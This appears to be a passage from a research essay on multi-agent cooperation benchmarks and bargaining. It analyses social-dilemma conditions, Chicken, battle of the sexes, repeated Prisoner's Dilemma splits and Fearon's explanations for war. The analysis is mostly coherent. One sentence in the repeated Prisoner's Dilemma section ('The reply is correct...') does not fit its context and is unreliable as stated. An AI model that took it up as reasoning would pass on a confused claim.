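The average score was about 0.43 on a scale from the worst possible result to the best. Scenarios that required negotiation, coordination or following a convention each lowered the expected score by 10 to 20 percentage points. These figures are weak evidence about current systems, because every team had to use Gemma 2, a model with nine billion parameters that sometimes produced no meaningful output.

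### What the definition of a social dilemma rules out

The standard definition helps explain why so many benchmarks have one agreed outcome. Leibo and colleagues took it in 2017 from work by Macy and Flache (2002), and later papers repeat it, including *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning* (2023) and *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* (2026). A symmetric two-player game is a social dilemma if it meets four conditions:

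1. R > P: mutual cooperation is better than mutual defection.
2. R > S: mutual cooperation is better than cooperating alone.
3. 2R > T + S: mutual cooperation gives the pair a larger total than one-sided defection.
4. T > R or P > S: a player has a reason to defect, out of greed or fear.

The third condition does the most to remove conflict over shares. *Tackling Asymmetric and Circular Sequential Social Dilemmas with Reinforcement Learning* (2022) writes it as R > (S + T)/2, which means that mutual cooperation (R) has a higher expected payoff than an equal chance of being the defector (T) or the victim (S).

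In any game that passes, players with different ideas of fairness can agree on mutual cooperation. It gives the largest total, by conditions 1 and 3, and is also best for the worse-off player. No outcome or lottery gives the pair more than 2R in total, so the worse-off player can never average more than R. If payoffs are positive and a breakdown gives both players zero, mutual cooperation also has the largest product, because the product of two numbers with a limited sum is largest when they are equal. Mutual cooperation therefore maximizes the utilitarian, egalitarian and Nash welfare functions. For symmetric two-player games, Stastny and colleagues' claim about social dilemmas is nearly true by definition.

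Some versions of Chicken meet the third condition, but others do not. The table applies this condition to the payoffs in the experiments and examples from earlier sections.

| Version of Chicken | Total if both yield, 2R | Total if one yields, T + S | Passes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aumann | 12 | 9 | Yes |
| Leibo and colleagues (also used by Lee and colleagues) | 6 | 5 | Yes |
| *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents* | 60 | 40 | Yes |
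| Garcia Segura and colleagues | 4 | 4 | No, equal |
| Lu and colleagues | 0 | 0 | No, equal |
| Ding and colleagues | 2 | 2 | No, equal |
| Reference payoffs and Melting Pot | 6 | 7 | No |
| Rachum and colleagues | 0 | 3 | No |

Only three of the eight versions are social dilemmas in this sense. Melting Pot's Prisoner's Dilemma qualifies, with a total payoff of 6 when both players cooperate against 5 when only one defects, but its Chicken does not.

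If the total payoff is larger when one player yields than when both do, both players do better on average with a fair lottery over who yields than with mutual yielding (3.5 each against 3 with the reference payoffs). The players therefore can't avoid the question of shares by both yielding, and they need a way to decide who gets the better role.

This also makes "cooperation rate" a misleading measure. If yielding counts as cooperation, two agents that always yield score 100%, while two that take turns yielding score 50% and earn more. An evaluator who used cooperation rate for both the Prisoner's Dilemma and Melting Pot's Chicken would reward the wrong behaviour in Chicken.

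Leibo and colleagues' version of Chicken qualifies as a social dilemma, but it is also a bargaining problem, because each selfish player prefers the outcome in which only the other yields.

Battle of the sexes fails the test more thoroughly. If giving in counts as cooperating and insisting on one's favourite counts as defecting, players miss each other when both give in or both insist, so R and P are both 0. When only one gives in, that player gets 2 and the other gets 3, so S = 2 and T = 3. The game therefore fails the first three conditions and meets only the fourth, so researchers who select games by this definition will leave it out. Stastny and colleagues likewise say that their asymmetric version isn't a sequential social dilemma, because no player gains by failing to coordinate.

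The definition for larger groups is less strict. *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games* (2024) uses a definition with counterparts to the first, second and fourth conditions but not the third. Reference Chicken would meet this definition. The paper's four environments include Clean Up and a sequential Snowdrift (Chicken) game, and in both the temptation to defect comes from greed. Group social dilemma benchmarks can therefore include conflict over shares, but researchers will miss it if they report only the group's total reward.

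Asymmetric games can also capture the conflict over shares. *Fairness over Equality* applies the social dilemma conditions to each player's payoffs separately, so mutual cooperation can be worth far more to one player than to the other. For this reason, Stastny and colleagues' asymmetric Coin Game is both a social dilemma and a bargaining problem.

### Unequal splits in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma

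The Prisoner's Dilemma, one of the usual benchmarks, arguably contains a conflict over shares too when it is repeated. The "folk theorems" in game theory show that patient players can sustain a wide range of outcomes in a repeated game by threatening to punish anyone who deviates. Stastny and colleagues use these theorems to treat each equilibrium of a repeated game as a possible norm.

For example, take the Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs given earlier (3 each for cooperating, 1 each for defecting, and 4 and 0 if only one defects). Suppose player 1 announces that it will defect in one round out of four and that player 2 must cooperate throughout, or player 1 will defect forever. Player 1 then averages 3.25 and player 2 averages 2.25. Player 2 would rather accept than fall back to 1, and no other arrangement would help one player without hurting the other. If player 1 defects in a share f of rounds,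 the players average

3 + f and 3 − 3f.

Player 2 does at least as well as under mutual defection as long as f is at most 2/3. At f = 2/3, player 1 gets 3.67 and player 2 gets 1. So even this game has many efficient outcomes that the players rank differently.

The reply is correct, so the two kinds of game differ only in degree. One way to measure the difference is to calculate how much player 2 loses for each point player 1 gains by moving away from an equal split.

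| Repeated game | Equal split | Efficient outcome that most favours player 1 | Player 2's loss per point gained by player 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 3, 3 | 4, 0 | 3 |
| Chicken, Leibo and colleagues | 3, 3 | 4, 1 | 2 |
| Chicken, reference payoffs | 3.5, 3.5 | 5, 2 | 1 |
| Battle of the sexes | 2.5, 2.5 | 3, 2 | 1 |

(Player 2 would not accept the outcome shown for the Prisoner's Dilemma, because it could get 1 by always defecting.)

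Designers looking for a common standard have a reason to care how much player 2 loses when player 1 gains, even though a selfish player 1 does not. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a more unequal split lowers the pair's total by two points for every point player 1 gains, so designers who value efficiency and designers who value equality will choose the same outcome. In battle of the sexes and reference Chicken, the total stays the same whoever benefits, so efficiency gives designers no reason to prefer an equal split.

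Equal sharing is also simpler in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because two players can cooperate in every round without deciding who goes first, as they must when taking turns. The folk theorems therefore weaken the claim that standard benchmarks contain no conflict over shares, but they don't make the Prisoner's Dilemma a good test of that conflict. An experimenter would have to look for extortionate arrangements such as the one above, which would appear in a plain cooperation rate only as some defection by player 1.

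### Why parties fight when both would prefer a deal

Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied bargaining and nuclear strategy, examined situations like these in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956). In them, several possible agreements are each better for both sides than no agreement, and each side would give in if it were certain that the other would not. The advantage therefore goes to the side that can make a demand and show that it cannot withdraw it. If both sides commit to incompatible demands, they reach no agreement.

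Chicken and battle of the sexes model the conflict over shares well. They have several efficient outcomes, each player can gain by insisting on the outcome it prefers, and both suffer if both insist. These features are enough to produce opponent-shaping agents that refuse to yield and crash into each other.

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why states sometimes fail to reach a settlement. War is costly, so there should usually be a settlement that both sides prefer to fighting. In a simplified version of his argument, two states dispute a territory worth 1. State A would win a war with probability 0.6, and fighting would cost each side 0.1. State A expects 0.5 from war, so it will accept any share above that. State B expects 0.3, so it will give up any share below 0.7. Both states therefore prefer any split that gives A between 0.5 and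 0.7 to war.

Fearon's first explanation for war is private information combined with a reason to misrepresent it. Suppose State A knows that its real chance of winning is 0.85, but State B still believes it is 0.6. State A now wants at least 0.75 and State B will concede at most 0.7, so no split is acceptable to both. State A could say that it is stronger than it looks, but a weak state would say the same, so State B has little reason to believe State A.

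Ordinary Chicken cannot produce this kind of conflict, because the payoffs are the same in every round and the players either know them or can learn them. Many crashes in Chicken also happen because neither player knows what the other is about to do, whereas Fearon's states go to war knowingly.

His second explanation is that the parties cannot commit to keeping an agreement. A state that expects to become stronger may promise not to demand more later, but it will have a reason to break that promise. The reference games leave this problem out too, since no player becomes stronger over time and turn-taking is self-enforcing.

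The third explanation, which Fearon considered less convincing, is that some goods cannot be divided. This one does fit the games, because in a single round one player gets the better outcome and the other gets the worse one, with nothing in between. A coin toss or turn-taking makes the division more flexible, and a side payment would too. In battle of the sexes, player 1 could choose Bach every time and pay player 2 half a point, leaving both with 2.5.

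Jesse Clifton's research agenda, *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (2020), applies this line of thought to advanced AI systems. It covers how they could make credible commitments and threats, and which bargaining procedures could keep them from carrying out destructive ones. These questions depend on commitment and credibility, which the payoff tables of Chicken and battle of the sexes do not represent.

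*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) separates three types of failure: miscoordination, conflict and collusion. A crash in Chicken can be either of the first two. It is miscoordination if each player expected the other to yield, and conflict if each knew the other was going straight and still refused to yield. An experimenter could tell these apart by letting one agent see the other's move before choosing its own. If the agent yields when it sees the other going straight, its earlier crash was a mistake, but if it still goes straight, it is knowingly refusing to yield.

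The report also lists seven factors that raise the risk of these failures. Two of them, information asymmetries and problems of commitment and trust, match Fearon's first two explanations. Others, such as network effects and selection pressures, concern larger populations, so a two-player game can't represent them.

### What the games leave out

The Melting Pot versions add some realism to the payoff tables, and a few other environments add more. The table compares them.

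| Feature of a conflict | Payoff tables | Melting Pot's Chicken and Bach or Stravinsky | Environments that include it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible commitment | No | Partly: a player can watch another gather resources | Territory, where claimed walls change colour |
| Private information about preferences | No | No: only inventories are hidden | Haggling can include it |
| Explicit offers | No | No | Fruit Market, haggling |
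| Agreements that the rules enforce | No | No | Fruit Market, where matching offers trigger the exchange |
| An outside option | No | Partly: arena players can look for another partner | Fruit Market, where farmers can grow both fruits themselves |
| Stakes that vary or cause lasting damage | No | No | Territory, where destruction is permanent |

An outside option can change who gets the larger share even if nobody uses it. Suppose that before a round of battle of the sexes, player 1 can leave and receive 2.5. If player 1 visibly turns this down, player 2 can infer that player 1 expects to meet at Bach, since meeting at Stravinsky would give player 1 only 2. Player 2 then does best by going to Bach. In the ordinary game, neither player can signal its plan this way.

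Private information and varying stakes also interact. Suppose that in each round, each player's favourite concert is worth 3 or 6 to them with equal probability, and only they know which. The less preferred concert is still worth 2. The players announce whether they care strongly about this round. If only one says they do, both go to that player's favourite. Otherwise they toss a fair coin.

If both players are honest about how strongly they care, each averages 3.625 per round. That is more than the 3.25 they would average by tossing a coin every round, because the players give way when they lose less by it. But a player who always claims to care strongly averages 3.875 against an honest partner, who averages 3. If both always make this claim, a coin toss decides every round and each averages 3.25.

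| | Player 2 is honest | Player 2 always claims to care |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 is honest** | 3.625, 3.625 | 3, 3.875 |
| **Player 1 always claims to care** | 3.875, 3 | 3.25, 3.25 |

This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, and it meets all four conditions for a social dilemma (the third by 7.25 to 6.875). The players have agreed on a fair rule for dividing the gain, but each has a reason to cheat. So the standard benchmarks and the bargaining games test different parts of the same problem. Two AI systems negotiating for different companies would have to agree on a rule and then trust each other's reports, and an agent could be good at only one of these.

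### Are small games useful as minimal tests?

Stastny and colleagues describe their asymmetric battle of the sexes as a minimal example of an environment in which disagreement over principles can make bargaining fail. Small games like this are useful because an experimenter can list every outcome, calculate the equilibria, and know exactly what a pair of agents missed. When two agents with full knowledge of each other's rewards keep going to different concerts, the experimenter can rule out deception and errors in perception or navigation.

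Small games also require little enough compute that researchers can do the hundreds of separate training runs a study of conventions may need. In a large environment, they may be able to do only a few.

However, a failure in a small game is weak evidence that advanced systems would fail in a similar dispute. Players of the matrix games can't talk, make offers or pay compensation, any of which could resolve a dispute if the systems want to settle. Capable agents may therefore miscoordinate less often than agents do in the simulation.

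The crash rate in a matrix game may also understate the danger of real conflict. An agent that crashes in Chicken gets a low payoff and plays again, whereas a real conflict can destroy what the parties were fighting over or remove one of them. Bluffing and secret preparation are impossible when everyone knows the payoffs and has only two moves. Because the error can go in either direction, the crash rate isn't a reliable upper or lower bound for anything outside the game.

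Leibo and colleagues show how a payoff table can leave out an important difference. Their two simulated worlds, Gathering and Wolfpack, mostly reduce to the same game, the Prisoner's Dilemma, but some changes to the experiment made agents more cooperative in one world and less cooperative in the other. A researcher who saw only the tables would have expected similar behaviour in both. Leibo and colleagues also note that real decisions are only roughly simultaneous. In Chicken, a driver who can see the other car start to turn can respond in time, so many of the crashes predicted from the table would not happen.

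Larger simulations have weaknesses too. Trivedi and colleagues think that hand-written rules won the Melting Pot contest partly because the four games were easy for people to understand. More visual detail did not make the strategic problem harder, and the winners' success depended on knowing which opponents were bots. Smith and colleagues' text-based settings include offers, persuasion and hidden information, but when an agent fails, it can be hard to tell whether the language model bargained badly or lost track of the task.

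Small games are most useful for comparing methods and checking explanations. If one learning rule crashes far more often than another under the same payoffs, that is a reason to expect trouble with that rule, and the equations can show the cause. Small games are much less useful for estimating how often AI systems will come into conflict, because even a very accurate measurement of Chicken would not show how the systems communicate, what they hide, or what they could do instead of making a deal.

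Researchers could narrow this gap by adding the missing features one at a time. They could start with battle of the sexes between separately trained agents, then make the stakes private, then allow messages, and finally allow side payments, recording each player's reward at every step. For example, if messages removed most failures when stakes were public but not when they were private, that would point to Fearon's first explanation. If failures continued with public stakes and side payments, disagreement about what is fair would be a more likely cause.
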